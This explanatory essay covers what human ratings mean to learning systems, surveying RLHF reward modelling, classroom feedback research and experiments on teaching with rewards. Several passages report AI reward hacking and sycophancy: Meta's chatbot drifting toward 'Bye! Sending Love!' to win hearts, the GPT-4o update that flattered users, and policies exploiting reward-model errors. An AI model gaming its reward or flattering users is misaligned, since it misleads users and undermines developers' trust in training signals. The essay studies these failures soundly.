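# What human feedback means to a learning system: evaluation, guidance, encouragement and expectation

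## How a human rating becomes training, and four things it can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems do. Developers use it when nobody can write down in advance what a good result looks like, as with many chatbot requests, such as those for a clear summary or a complaint in the right tone. Early experiments applied it to video games, and ChatGPT's release in 2022 made it famous. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now counts it as one component of post-training, the methods developers apply to a language model after it has learned to predict text.

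A rater is any person whose feedback goes into training, such as a paid annotator, a user clicking a button under a reply, or somebody teaching a robot live. A reward learner is a system that changes its behaviour, or its estimate of what people want, in response to that feedback. The usual method treats each rating as a measure of quality, which is often what the rater intended. But people also use feedback to direct, encourage and convey what they expect, and a click without a comment looks the same in every case.

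### Policy, reward and discounting

Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The thermostat observes a state (the room is at 65°F) and takes an action (heater on or heater off). It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. At first the policy is more or less random, and the temperature swings. Through much trial and error, the thermostat settles on something like "on below 70, off otherwise", because that rule leads to more reward.

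A learner that acts more than once has to weigh immediate rewards against later ones, usually with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1 timing makes no difference.

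Chatbot training usually simplifies this. The prompt is the state, and the entire reply is one action that receives a single reward, with no discounting. The episode ends with the reply because the next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on what the model just wrote. This one-reply version is standard, though developers can also treat a conversation as one longer episode.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

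An engineer wrote the thermostat's reward by hand, but a chatbot's reward comes from people's judgements, through a method that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts), and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the score a rater would give. Finally, the chatbot writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

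Raters are asked for comparisons mostly because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real pair from a public dataset. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second answer.

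To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is about 73%. A gap of 0 would give 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If the rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, the penalty is 0.31, and it would be 1.31 if the two scores were swapped.

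Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between scores matters. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect and is just better than the alternative shown.

Strength of preference is mostly lost too. In early work on Claude, Anthropic had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the marks to a binary choice before training the reward model. Some of the strength can be recovered when many raters judge similar pairs, since a 95–5 split implies a wider gap in reward than a 55–45 split. But this confuses intensity with agreement, so if every rater mildly prefers A, the fitted gap will be enormous.

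The reason for the choice is not recorded either. The rater may have liked the Ramaphosa answer because it was true, because it was fuller, or because of the cautious advice at the end. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) make the general complaint that binary votes leave developers guessing which aspect of an output drove the rating. The record also doesn't show what, if anything, the rater wanted the model to do next.

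The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) includes an analysis suggesting that the loss is small. In a dataset that combines binary preferences with scores and written feedback, the binary preferences held most of the information needed to recover the overall preference, and the scores and writing added only a little. That is a good reason to use binary labels for finding out which answer people like better. But it can't show whether the labels lose the rater's purpose, because the analysis measured success by how well the preference was recovered. According to the survey, narrower aims, such as locating the step where a chain of reasoning goes wrong, need richer feedback.

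A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters, so a policy trained hard enough to maximize its scores will find answers that exploit its mistakes. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the score during the last stage of training. The penalty grows as the policy drifts away from the model they started with. It limits how far the policy can exploit an error but doesn't identify the error, and raters are usually not available at this stage to point it out.

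### Spots and bells

A thumbs-up on a single reply is a simpler signal than a comparison. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes et al., 2023) represents human feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns some feedback. In the simplest case, there is one output and the function returns 0 or 1, which leaves open how a learner should interpret the 1.

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) drew a useful distinction between two kinds of meaning. "Those spots mean measles" is an example of natural meaning, because nobody can add "but he hasn't got measles" without contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains natural meaning as a kind of causal relation, like the one between smoke and fire. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full in a different way, because somebody rang the bell to communicate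 that. They still mean it even if the conductor miscounted. Roughly, a person means something by an act, in Grice's sense, if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience recognising that intention.

On the literal reading of feedback, a rating is like the spots. The learner takes it as a measurement of quality, or as a quantity to maximise, whatever the rater meant by it. On the communicative reading, a rating is a message, like the bell, and the learner has to infer what the rater wanted it to conclude.

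Meta has run a nearly pure test of the literal reading. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would tap a heart under a reply, and used that prediction as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. Users tapped hearts on about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. Training with the heaviest weight on hearts raised their rate by 28% in a live test, while the helpfulness score fell. When Han and colleagues optimized too hard for hearts, the chatbot could start ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

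The reward model correctly predicted that affectionate goodbyes attract hearts, so better prediction wouldn't have helped. The mistake was treating a heart that meant "goodbye, this was nice" as a reason to produce more goodbyes.

OpenAI had a more public version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) names this signal as a likely contributor, but the company had made several changes at once and called its assessment early, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. Managers had also launched the update partly because test users seemed to like it. OpenAI concluded that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

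Experiments in which people train a simulated learner suggest that they often use reward as a message, but not every rating is necessarily one. Grice's definition requires the rater to have an audience in mind and to want that audience to recognise the intention. Someone who grimaces at a robot's cleaning gives it information without meaning to. A person who taps a heart may be addressing the chatbot, the company, or nobody in particular.

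The position of paid annotators is only slightly clearer. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely state what role annotators' judgements should play. Annotators might stand in for the designers and answer as they would, give independent evidence about some fact, or exercise a kind of authority as representatives of the public. The same rating would deserve different treatment in each role.

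### One click on a half-right draft

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord who has kept a deposit. The first half of the draft has the correct dates and a firm, polite tone. The second half demands the wrong sum and sets no deadline. The tenant clicks thumbs-up and leaves no comment.

Clicks like the tenant's are unusual. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, found thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a learner should take this rarity into account, because an optional rating probably marks a stronger reaction than one the system asked for. That's sensible, but Meta's hearts were even rarer and often came with a goodbye. Rarity is some evidence that the tenant cared, but it doesn't show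 what they cared about.

Perhaps the tenant meant "good enough", since they can correct the sum by hand and are happy to have the letter. This is evaluation, feedback that judges something the learner has already done. The learner should raise its estimate of this draft and become more likely to produce drafts like it. The literal reading gives roughly the right update, but "good enough" does not mean "correct", so the learner should not become surer of the sum.

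The tenant may instead have liked the opening and meant "continue this way". This is guidance, feedback that indicates what the learner should do next or differently. The chatbot should keep the tone and the careful dates when it rewrites the second half, but its estimate of the present draft can stay the same. Metz and colleagues formally distinguish evaluative feedback, which attaches a value to behaviour the learner has shown, from what they call instructive feedback, which supplies the desired behaviour itself and assigns it a high value. A training set-up in which the episode ends with the reply cannot represent a request about the next reply, so it will credit the request to the whole finished letter, including the wrong sum.

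A teacher might put a tick on the same letter to mean "keep trying". Encouragement is feedback meant to keep the learner trying, whatever the quality of the work. It ought to make the learner try the letter again when it might otherwise have given up or switched to an easier task, without raising its opinion of the draft. It is unclear whether a chatbot has persistence to encourage, but people may be kind to one without considering this. Taking feedback literally can do the most damage when the feedback is encouragement, because a kind rater will click again on an equally bad second draft, and each click will count as more evidence of quality.

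Finally, the click may express an expectation, which is a belief about the learner's future behaviour, or its results, that shapes the feedback or is conveyed by it. The chatbot has got sums right all week, so the tenant takes this error for a slip and clicks thumbs-up to mean "the next one will be right". The learner should then keep its estimate of this draft unchanged and revise the standard the next draft has to meet. If the chatbot produced the same letter again, a tenant who had meant "good enough" would have no complaint, but one who had expected better would probably click thumbs-down. Recording the first draft as a success would not account for that change.

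One rating can have several of these meanings at once. With a single click, the tenant may mean that the opening is good enough to send, that the rest should be written in the same style, and that they expect the sum to be right next time. In conversation, people can separate these meanings with a few extra words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives an example of a speaker who cancels an unwanted implication by adding "I do not mean to imply". The tenant can't add "but check the sum" to a bare thumbs-up, so the learner has to divide the credit itself, giving some to the opening, some to the plan of continuing in that style, and none to the wrong figure. It can use information about the rater and the occasion to estimate how likely each meaning is, but it can't act on those estimates when the whole letter gets a single score.

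## What classroom research says about kinds of feedback

Education researchers were comparing kinds of feedback long before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Pupils usually get words, marks or rewards rather than a click, so classroom studies can separate some of what a thumbs-up combines. Much of the later work starts from a model in *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007), which defines feedback as information about someone's performance or understanding, whether it comes from a teacher, a book or the pupil's own checking. Feedback is meant to close the gap between where the pupil is and where the pupil should be. Pupils can also close that gap by lowering or abandoning the goal, which is one way feedback can backfire.

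### Three questions at four levels

Suppose a 14-year-old has to write an essay arguing which cause of the Second World War mattered most. The draft gets its dates right and lists five causes, but it gives the Treaty of Versailles a single line and never picks a main cause.

Hattie and Timperley argue that useful feedback answers three questions: "Where am I going?" (the goal), "How am I going?" (progress towards it) and "Where to next?" (how to make better progress). Feedback can answer them at four levels. If a pupil is writing an essay, feedback at the task level is about the essay, and at the process level it is about the method of writing it. At the self-regulation level it is about how the pupil monitors and directs the work, and at the self level it is about the pupil as a person.

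| Level | Where am I going? | How am I going? | Where to next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "The essay has to argue for one main cause." | "Your dates are right, but Versailles gets one line." | "Add a paragraph on the Treaty of Versailles." |
| Process | "Each paragraph should tie its evidence to your claim." | "You list the causes without weighing them." | "Ask of each cause whether war would have come without it." |
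| Self-regulation | "You should be able to judge for yourself whether an argument holds." | "You spotted the weak ending on your own." | "You know what an opening needs. Check yours against that." |
| Self | | "You are a great student." | |

The advice about Versailles and the opening and the remark about the great student follow Hattie and Timperley's examples. In their model every question applies at every level, but two cells in the bottom row are empty here because it's hard to think of a remark about the pupil as a person that sets a goal or names a next step. They acknowledge that praise addressed to pupils contains little information that answers any of the three questions.

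The "How am I going?" column corresponds to evaluation, and the "Where to next?" column to guidance. The fit is good, though one comment can give both. A pupil told to "add a paragraph on the Treaty of Versailles" also learns that the draft has too little on it.

"Where am I going?" has no counterpart among the four meanings. It resembles expectation, but a goal is what the pupil should achieve, and an expectation is a belief about what the pupil will achieve. A teacher can set the goal of a convincing argument and privately expect a muddle. (Research on what such expectations do to pupils is a separate field.)

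Of the four meanings, encouragement fits Hattie and Timperley's grid worst. The grid sorts comments by what they are about, whereas the four meanings depend on what the giver wants, so a comment's cell often doesn't show its purpose. "You are a great student" may be an attempt to keep the pupil going, or a sincere verdict on the pupil's ability. Hattie and Timperley also place the confidence to carry on with a task under self-regulation. They put "Great effort" at the self level beside "Good girl", but a few paragraphs later they write that praise for effort does more good than praise for the person.

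Teachers seem to give more feedback on "How am I going?" than on the goal or the next step. Brooks and colleagues recorded 12 hours of lessons in 13 Queensland primary schools in 2019. *Feedback That Leads to Improvement in Student Essays* (Hattie, Crivelli and colleagues, 2021) reports that half of the words of feedback in those recordings addressed that question, 31% addressed the goal, and 19% the next step. It also reports that 79% of the feedback was at the task level and less than 1% at the self level. Hattie and Timperley, however, cite an older study of 65 teachers in which praise was the most common kind of feedback. The classrooms may have differed, or the two teams may have counted differently, since a remark like "Good boy, that is correct" could count as either task feedback or praise.

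Hattie and Timperley argue that feedback on process and self-regulation helps deep understanding most, and feedback about the self helps least. Task feedback helps when the pupil can use it to improve a method. But their tables of average effects don't sort studies by these levels, so the ranking rests on argument and individual experiments.

### What an effect size measures

Nearly all the averages in this field are effect sizes. An effect size (d) is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the groups:

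d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Suppose 25 pupils revise the war essay with written comments and average 68 marks, while 25 others revise it without comments and average 62. The standard deviations are 11 and 13. Then s = √[(24 × 121 + 24 × 169) / 48] = √145, which is about 12, and d = 6 / 12 = 0.5. If the marks follow a bell curve, about 69% of the pupils with comments did better than the average pupil without them.

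Dividing by the spread lets researchers combine results from essays marked out of 100 and spelling tests marked out of 20. But the same 6 marks would give d = 1 in a class whose marks spread half as widely, so a study of very similar pupils can report a larger effect even if they learned no more. Some newer reviews use Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples. In the original example, g would be 0.49.

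### The 2007 averages

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of one question. Hattie had earlier pooled more than 500 meta-analyses, on topics such as homework and class size, and found a typical effect size of 0.40 on achievement. For feedback, Hattie and Timperley report an average of 0.79, which would place it among the strongest of those influences. When they split feedback by kind, cues averaged 1.10, corrective feedback 0.37, reward 0.31, punishment 0.20 and praise 0.14.

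The 0.79 is hard to reconstruct. The accompanying table lists 13 averages from earlier meta-analyses, ranging from 1.24 for pupils in special education down to 0.12 for teacher praise. Their unweighted mean is 0.53. The table gives the number of effects behind 12 of the averages, and weighting those 12 by that number gives a mean of about 0.45.

The figures for separate kinds of feedback also need careful reading. The figure for cues, or hints, is 1.10, but this is probably not the effect of guidance alone, because the meta-analyses of cues in that table mix them with correction, participation or reinforcement. Corrective feedback gets 0.37, yet later in the article Hattie and Timperley call it powerful and cite averages between 0.74 and 1.13, which come from the same combinations of methods. "Reinforcement" gets 0.94 from a single meta-analysis, three times the figure for reward. Because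 the labels are so loose, it's safer to rely on the broad pattern that Hattie and Timperley describe. Effects were highest where pupils got information about a task and how to do it better, and lower for praise, rewards and punishment.

They doubt that a sticker or an award is feedback, because it contains so little information about the work. They also cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, in which tangible rewards reduced people's own motivation for interesting tasks (effect size −0.68) but not for dull ones (0.18).

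### Feedback that lowers performance

A decade earlier, in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi had gathered 607 comparisons between people who received information about their performance and people who didn't. Many of the studies took place outside schools. Feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41), but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons.

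Chance alone would produce some negative results. But with 20 people in each group and a true effect of 0.41, only about one comparison in ten would be negative, far fewer than the third observed.

Later papers quote two sets of figures from this meta-analysis. Hattie, Crivelli and colleagues give an average effect of 0.41, with "close to 40%" of effects negative, while Hattie and Timperley give 0.38 and 32%. The figures seem to differ because Hattie and Timperley's are based on 470 effects, while the higher ones (0.41 and about 38% negative) are based on all 607.

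In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a short later account, Kluger and DeNisi base their explanation on attention. They argue that people regulate what they do by comparing feedback with a goal, but act only on the gaps they attend to. Feedback that directs attention to the task can help, while feedback that directs it to the self takes up mental resources the task needs and stirs up feelings that get in the way.

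Kluger and DeNisi's averages fit this account reasonably well, though most of the comparisons are between different studies. Feedback with praise had an average effect of 0.09, against 0.34 without it. The average was 0.08 where the threat to self-esteem was high and 0.47 where it was low, and feedback designed to discourage people averaged −0.14. Task complexity mattered as much, with an average of 0.55 for simple tasks and 0.03 for very complex ones. Kluger and DeNisi remark that the people who most need feedback probably gain the least from the usual kind, and they advise giving feedback only together with clear goals.

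Hattie and Timperley mislabelled one of these results. Kluger and DeNisi had compared feedback that included the correct solution (0.43) with feedback that didn't (0.25). Hattie and Timperley presented these as feedback that an answer is correct and feedback that it is incorrect, and concluded that feedback works better on right answers than on wrong ones. But Kluger and DeNisi had found no average difference between telling people they had succeeded and telling them they had failed. Correctly labelled, the result is modest evidence that pupils gain more from seeing the right answer than from only being told whether their own was right.

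### Starting again from the original studies

Critics have objected to Hattie's method of averaging the averages of meta-analyses. The bluntest was Bergeron (2017), a statistician at the University of Ottawa, who argued in *How to Engage in Pseudoscience With Real Data* that Hattie had broken basic rules about collecting, analysing and interpreting data. Bergeron also called it wilful blindness to keep defending the work after learning of the criticism.

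In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) acknowledge technical problems with the earlier method. It gave every meta-analysis the same weight, whatever its size. In the 2007 table, 35 effects from special education would count for as much as Kluger and DeNisi's 470. The method also assumed one true effect behind all the studies, and it could count a study several times if several meta-analyses had included it.

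Hattie and Hamilton (2019) address common challenges to meta-analysis in a question-and-answer section of *Education Cargo Cults Must Die*. Wisniewski and colleagues give a more useful reply because they reanalysed the original studies behind 32 meta-analyses, removing duplicates and weighting each result by its precision. Their analysis covered 435 studies with 994 effects and about 61,000 participants. They defend averaging unlike studies as a first step towards finding out what makes the results differ.

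The average effect was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Wisniewski and colleagues then removed 35 extreme values, which lowered the average to 0.48. The most extreme values came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward. It listed an effect of 11.98 for one small mathematics study, meaning that the rewarded pupils would have averaged nearly 12 standard deviations above the comparison group. Wisniewski and colleagues couldn't work out where that number came from, and the meta-analysis's author didn't reply to them.

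They think their average of 0.48 is so far below the earlier 0.79 mainly because they excluded studies that lacked data, had no educational setting or didn't measure learning. A year later, Hattie, Crivelli and colleagues cited the same paper but gave its average as 0.53 across 553 studies.

Wisniewski and colleagues sorted some of the effects into three kinds of feedback:

| Kind of feedback | Effects | Average d | 95% interval for the average |
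|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

A gold star on the war essay would be a reward, and "The treaty was signed in 1919, not 1918" would be corrective feedback. A comment would count as high-information feedback only if it also helped the pupil manage the work, for example by suggesting that they check every date against the textbook's timeline before handing the essay in.

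### How far to trust the 0.99

An effect of 0.99 would raise the class average in the worked example by about 12 marks. There are several reasons to doubt that a teacher who started writing fuller comments would see a gain close to that.

The classification is based on limited evidence. Only 319 of the 959 effects left after the clean-up were assigned a kind of feedback, and the high-information average is based on 42. The coders worked from article abstracts, which seldom quote what a teacher wrote or said. The definition of high-information feedback is also inconsistent. In the methods section it must include something about self-regulation, but in the discussion it includes this only "sometimes".

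The three averages also come largely from different studies, with different pupils, subjects and tests. Researchers who explain mistakes and teach self-monitoring may also give longer lessons, or use a final test closer to what they taught. Either could raise scores, so the differences between the averages may not be due to the feedback alone.

Average effects also differed noticeably by study design and publication type. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42, while those that tested the same pupils before and after averaged 0.63. Pupils often improve over a term for reasons unrelated to feedback, which could have raised the second figure. Journal articles averaged 0.49 and dissertations 0.36. The journal results, but not the dissertation results, were lopsided in the way one would expect if small studies with weak results stay unpublished.

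These two biases probably don't explain the ranking by themselves. Even in an impossibly bad case, where every high-information effect came from a before-and-after study in a journal and every corrective effect from a controlled study in a dissertation, the design gap of 0.21 and the publication gap of 0.13 would together account for about 0.34, if they simply add. The gap between high-information and corrective feedback is 0.53. The biases may still account for a good part of the 0.99, and differences that nobody coded, such as the length of the lessons, could explain some of the rest.

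Results vary a great deal even within one kind of feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues estimate that 74% of the variation among the high-information results is not due to chance. The interval in the table is for the average effect, so the effect in a new class could easily fall outside it. The evidence is also old, with a median publication year of 1985 and only 15% of the effects coming from the 15 years before the analysis.

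The low figures for praise and reward need a different caution, because most of the effects measure test scores and similar results. Those are a fair test of guidance, but encouragement is supposed to keep a pupil working. Hattie and Timperley cite evidence that positive feedback makes people more likely to return to an activity or persist in it, so praise could achieve that and still add little to a pupil's marks. Much also depends on how pupils interpret praise, which researchers have studied in separate experiments. This argument is weaker for rewards. Wisniewski and colleagues found 109 effects on motivation, averaging 0.33. About a fifth were negative, and rewards or punishments accounted for 86% of those.

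### Newer reviews

A sobering recent estimate comes from *The impact of Feedback on student attainment* (2021), a review by Newman and colleagues at the EPPI-Centre in London. The review included only school studies published since 2000 in which feedback was the entire intervention. Of the 51 studies, 40 assigned pupils to groups at random. Pupils who got the feedback did better by g = 0.17 (interval 0.09 to 0.25), or about 2 marks on the war essay.

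Part of the drop from 0.48 probably reflects better studies. The comparison was also harder, because some control groups got the usual classroom feedback instead of none. A teacher deciding whether to change how they mark is also comparing the change with usual feedback, so 0.17 is the better guide to what it might achieve. Newman and colleagues had too few studies of each kind of feedback to say with much confidence which kinds work best.

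Reviews of computer-based feedback are more informative on that point, because a program's feedback is easier to classify than a teacher's. Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen (2015), whose figures Hattie, Crivelli and colleagues report, found an average effect of 0.05 for marking an answer right or wrong, 0.32 for supplying the correct answer, and 0.49 for an explanation. A 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues found the same order, with averages of 0.23, 0.36 and 0.69, according to Clearing House Unterricht's summary in *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026). Feedback on how pupils monitor their own thinking averaged 0.52, less than explanations, which fits poorly with the idea that self-regulation is what makes feedback powerful. But each of these averages comes from only 7 to 14 studies, and the two reviews probably share some of them.

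*A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found an overall effect of 0.41 for digital feedback across 116 interventions. Whether feedback comes from a person or from AI may matter less than what it contains, though there isn't yet enough evidence to be sure. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies and found no significant difference in learning, but the interval, −0.11 to 0.60, was wide enough to include a sizeable difference.

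The timing of feedback can change which kind works best. Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong (2019), in *Supporting learning from text*, combined 104 comparisons of reading with and without feedback. Explanations and correct answers helped more than simply marking answers right or wrong when feedback came straight after the text, but the kind of feedback made no difference when it interrupted the reading. This may be because readers who are still trying to understand a text have little attention left for an explanation.

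### Comparisons within one study

Experiments that give different feedback to comparable pupils avoid the weakness of comparing separate studies. Hattie and Timperley describe several such experiments, and the results complicate the claim by Wisniewski and colleagues that feedback works better when it contains more information.

In an experiment by Ruth Butler (1988), pupils who got only written comments learned more, while pupils who got marks, with or without comments, did not. This is hard to explain by a simple rule that more information leads to more learning, since adding a mark to the comments removed their benefit. But it fits Kluger and DeNisi's account if a mark turns a pupil's attention from the work to their own standing.

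Kulhavy and colleagues (1985) gave readers of short passages feedback of increasing complexity on multiple-choice questions. Readers who saw only the correct answer later did better than those who also got explanations of why the other options were wrong. The researchers suspected that discussing the wrong answers had helped people remember them. In a 2013 experiment by Butler, Godbole and Marsh, which Swart and colleagues describe, explanations helped students answer questions that required an inference, but for questions about definitions the correct answer alone did just as well. This suggests that feedback on the pupil's failure to weigh the causes should include an explanation, but a wrong treaty date needs only a correction.

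Hattie, Crivelli and colleagues' own study is the closest match to the war essay. It followed 3,204 school and university students who submitted an essay through Turnitin's marking software, received comments, and handed in a revision an average of 19 days later. Coders sorted the comments by type, and "where to next" comments were associated with the largest gains between the two versions.

This result supports guidance, but less firmly than an experiment would. Teachers chose which comments to give to whom, and drafts that lend themselves to specific advice may be the easiest to improve. The teacher who asked for a paragraph on Versailles would normally also mark the revision, and may reward the pupil for following the request. Some of the researchers work for Turnitin. Still, the result agrees with what students think feedback is for. Hattie told McKibben, in *The Feedback Disconnect in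 the Classroom*, that students who got no "where to next" comments claimed they had received no feedback at all.

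## Do people use reward as an incentive or as a message?

A user who can give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is more like someone training a dog with treats and scoldings than a teacher who can write down what is wrong with an essay. Psychologists long assumed that people who teach this way reward the right behaviour and rely on the learner to pursue the reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), tested that assumption against the alternative that people use rewards and punishments as messages to the learner.

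In one example, two-year-old Alex uses the toilet for the first time and his parents give him candy. If the candy is reinforcement, they want him to conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. If it is communication, they want him to conclude that using the toilet must be correct, because they gave him candy for it. Alex will probably use the toilet again in either case, so a single action can't show which hypothesis is right. The hypotheses make different predictions only when the behaviour takes several steps.

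### Two model learners

Ho and colleagues described each hypothesis through the learner it suits. The first learner is a reward maximiser, which reads feedback literally. It gives every action a value:

Q(s_t, a_t) = f_t + max_π E[γf_{t+1} + γ²f_{t+2} + … | s_t, a_t]

Here s_t is the state, a_t is the action, and f_t is the teacher's feedback, which ranges from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats). The rest of the formula adds up later feedback, discounted by γ, assuming the learner follows the policy π that collects the most of it. In each state, the learner picks the action with the highest value.

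The second is an action-signalling learner, which reads feedback communicatively. It treats each treat or scolding as evidence about π*, the target policy the teacher has in mind, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h_t) ∝ P(π*) × P(f_0 | s_0, a_0, π*) × … × P(f_t | s_t, a_t, π*)

The history h_t contains every state, action and piece of feedback so far. P(π*) is the probability the learner initially gave a target, and each later factor is the probability that a teacher with that target would have given the feedback the learner received. The learner then picks the action most likely to be correct.

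Suppose a dog can go up or right from its first tile, and at first treats both as equally likely to be what the teacher wants. If it goes up and gets treats, the probability that "up" is correct rises from 50% to 88% under the likelihood function that Ho and colleagues used. A second helping raises it to 98%, and a third adds less than two points. If the teacher did not respond, the probability would not change. For the reward maximiser, however, the third helping is worth as much as the first.

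### The loop through the garden

Fido's owner wants him to walk to the house without trampling the flowers. The yard is a three-by-three grid of tiles. Fido starts at the bottom left and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden, so the correct route is up, up, right, right.

Suppose the owner gives +1 for every correct step, including a step out of the garden, and −1 for every wrong one. An action-signalling Fido learns the route. A reward-maximising Fido can do better by turning back just before the house:

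| Step | Feedback | Discounted at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | +1 | 1.00 |
| Up | +1 | 0.90 |
| Right | +1 | 0.81 |
| Down, into the garden | −1 | −0.73 |
| Down, still in the garden | −1 | −0.66 |
| Left, back to the start | +1 | 0.59 |
| Total | +2 | 1.92 |

This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. Each lap begins six steps after the one before, so it counts 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, times as much. Looping forever is worth 1.92 / (1 − 0.53), or about 4.09. Finishing the task is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, and then the rewards end. A shorter loop, which leaves the garden one tile earlier, collects three rewards and one punishment and is worth about 5.76 from the start.

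A time limit doesn't necessarily help. If Fido has ten steps and doesn't discount, he can do one long lap and then go in, earning 6 instead of 4. Discounting helps if it is steep enough. Finishing beats the long loop when the discount factor γ is below about 0.87, and beats the shorter one when γ is below about 0.74.

Computer scientists had met this problem when they gave learning programs extra rewards for partial progress, a practice called shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do it safely. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and pays the following bonus for a move from state s to state s′:

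F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. With γ = 1, for example, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the bonuses around any loop sum to zero. Fido's first three steps earn 3, so in a safe scheme the steps back to the start would total −3. Under the owner's scheme they total only −1 (−1, −1, +1), so Fido gains 2 each time he completes the loop.

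A program can work out such bonuses for a whole grid, but Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, point out that this is very hard for a person who has to respond to each step as it happens. An easier but rougher fix is to keep the rewards for most correct steps small. If entering the house earns +1 and each mistake earns −1, the owner can keep both garden loops from earning a net reward by giving less than a third of a point for each of the other correct steps. The experiments tested whether people do anything like this.

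### Feedback on single steps

In Experiment 1a, 39 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each trained 24 virtual dogs. Each dog took one step, and the trials covered every possible step on the grid, so the responses showed which steps each person would reward. Participants responded with a slider that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. Every trial had a new dog, so a dog's history could not affect the responses.

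Ho and colleagues also asked which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to nothing. Of the 39 participants, 35 thought a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises. The researchers used each participant's judgements to decide whether a loop through the garden was a net gain for the dog. They counted pacing back and forth on the path as a positive cycle only if the feedback was positive in both directions. By these criteria, 36 of the 39 "knowingly" produced at least one positive cycle.

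"Knowingly" is too strong, because participants saw the steps of a loop separately, in random order and with different dogs, and nobody asked whether they had noticed that the steps joined up. Even so, the long loop earned 1.20 on average, and for 38 of the 39 maps a patient reward maximiser (γ = 0.99) would have gone round in circles.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues, reported the same data. It also gives the figure 36 of 39, but as the number of people whose feedback on the long loop added up to more than zero. Only one participant's feedback looked designed for a reward maximiser.

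Participants sent different messages. In the 2019 analysis, 15 of them rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-signalling model predicts. Another 16 marked permitted places, rewarding any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Most of these 16 had understood the task, since 11 of them mentioned the house when describing what the dog should learn. The remaining 8 participants fell into smaller groups. The 2015 paper measured similarity differently and got groups of 17, 17 and 5, so the groupings depend partly on the measure.

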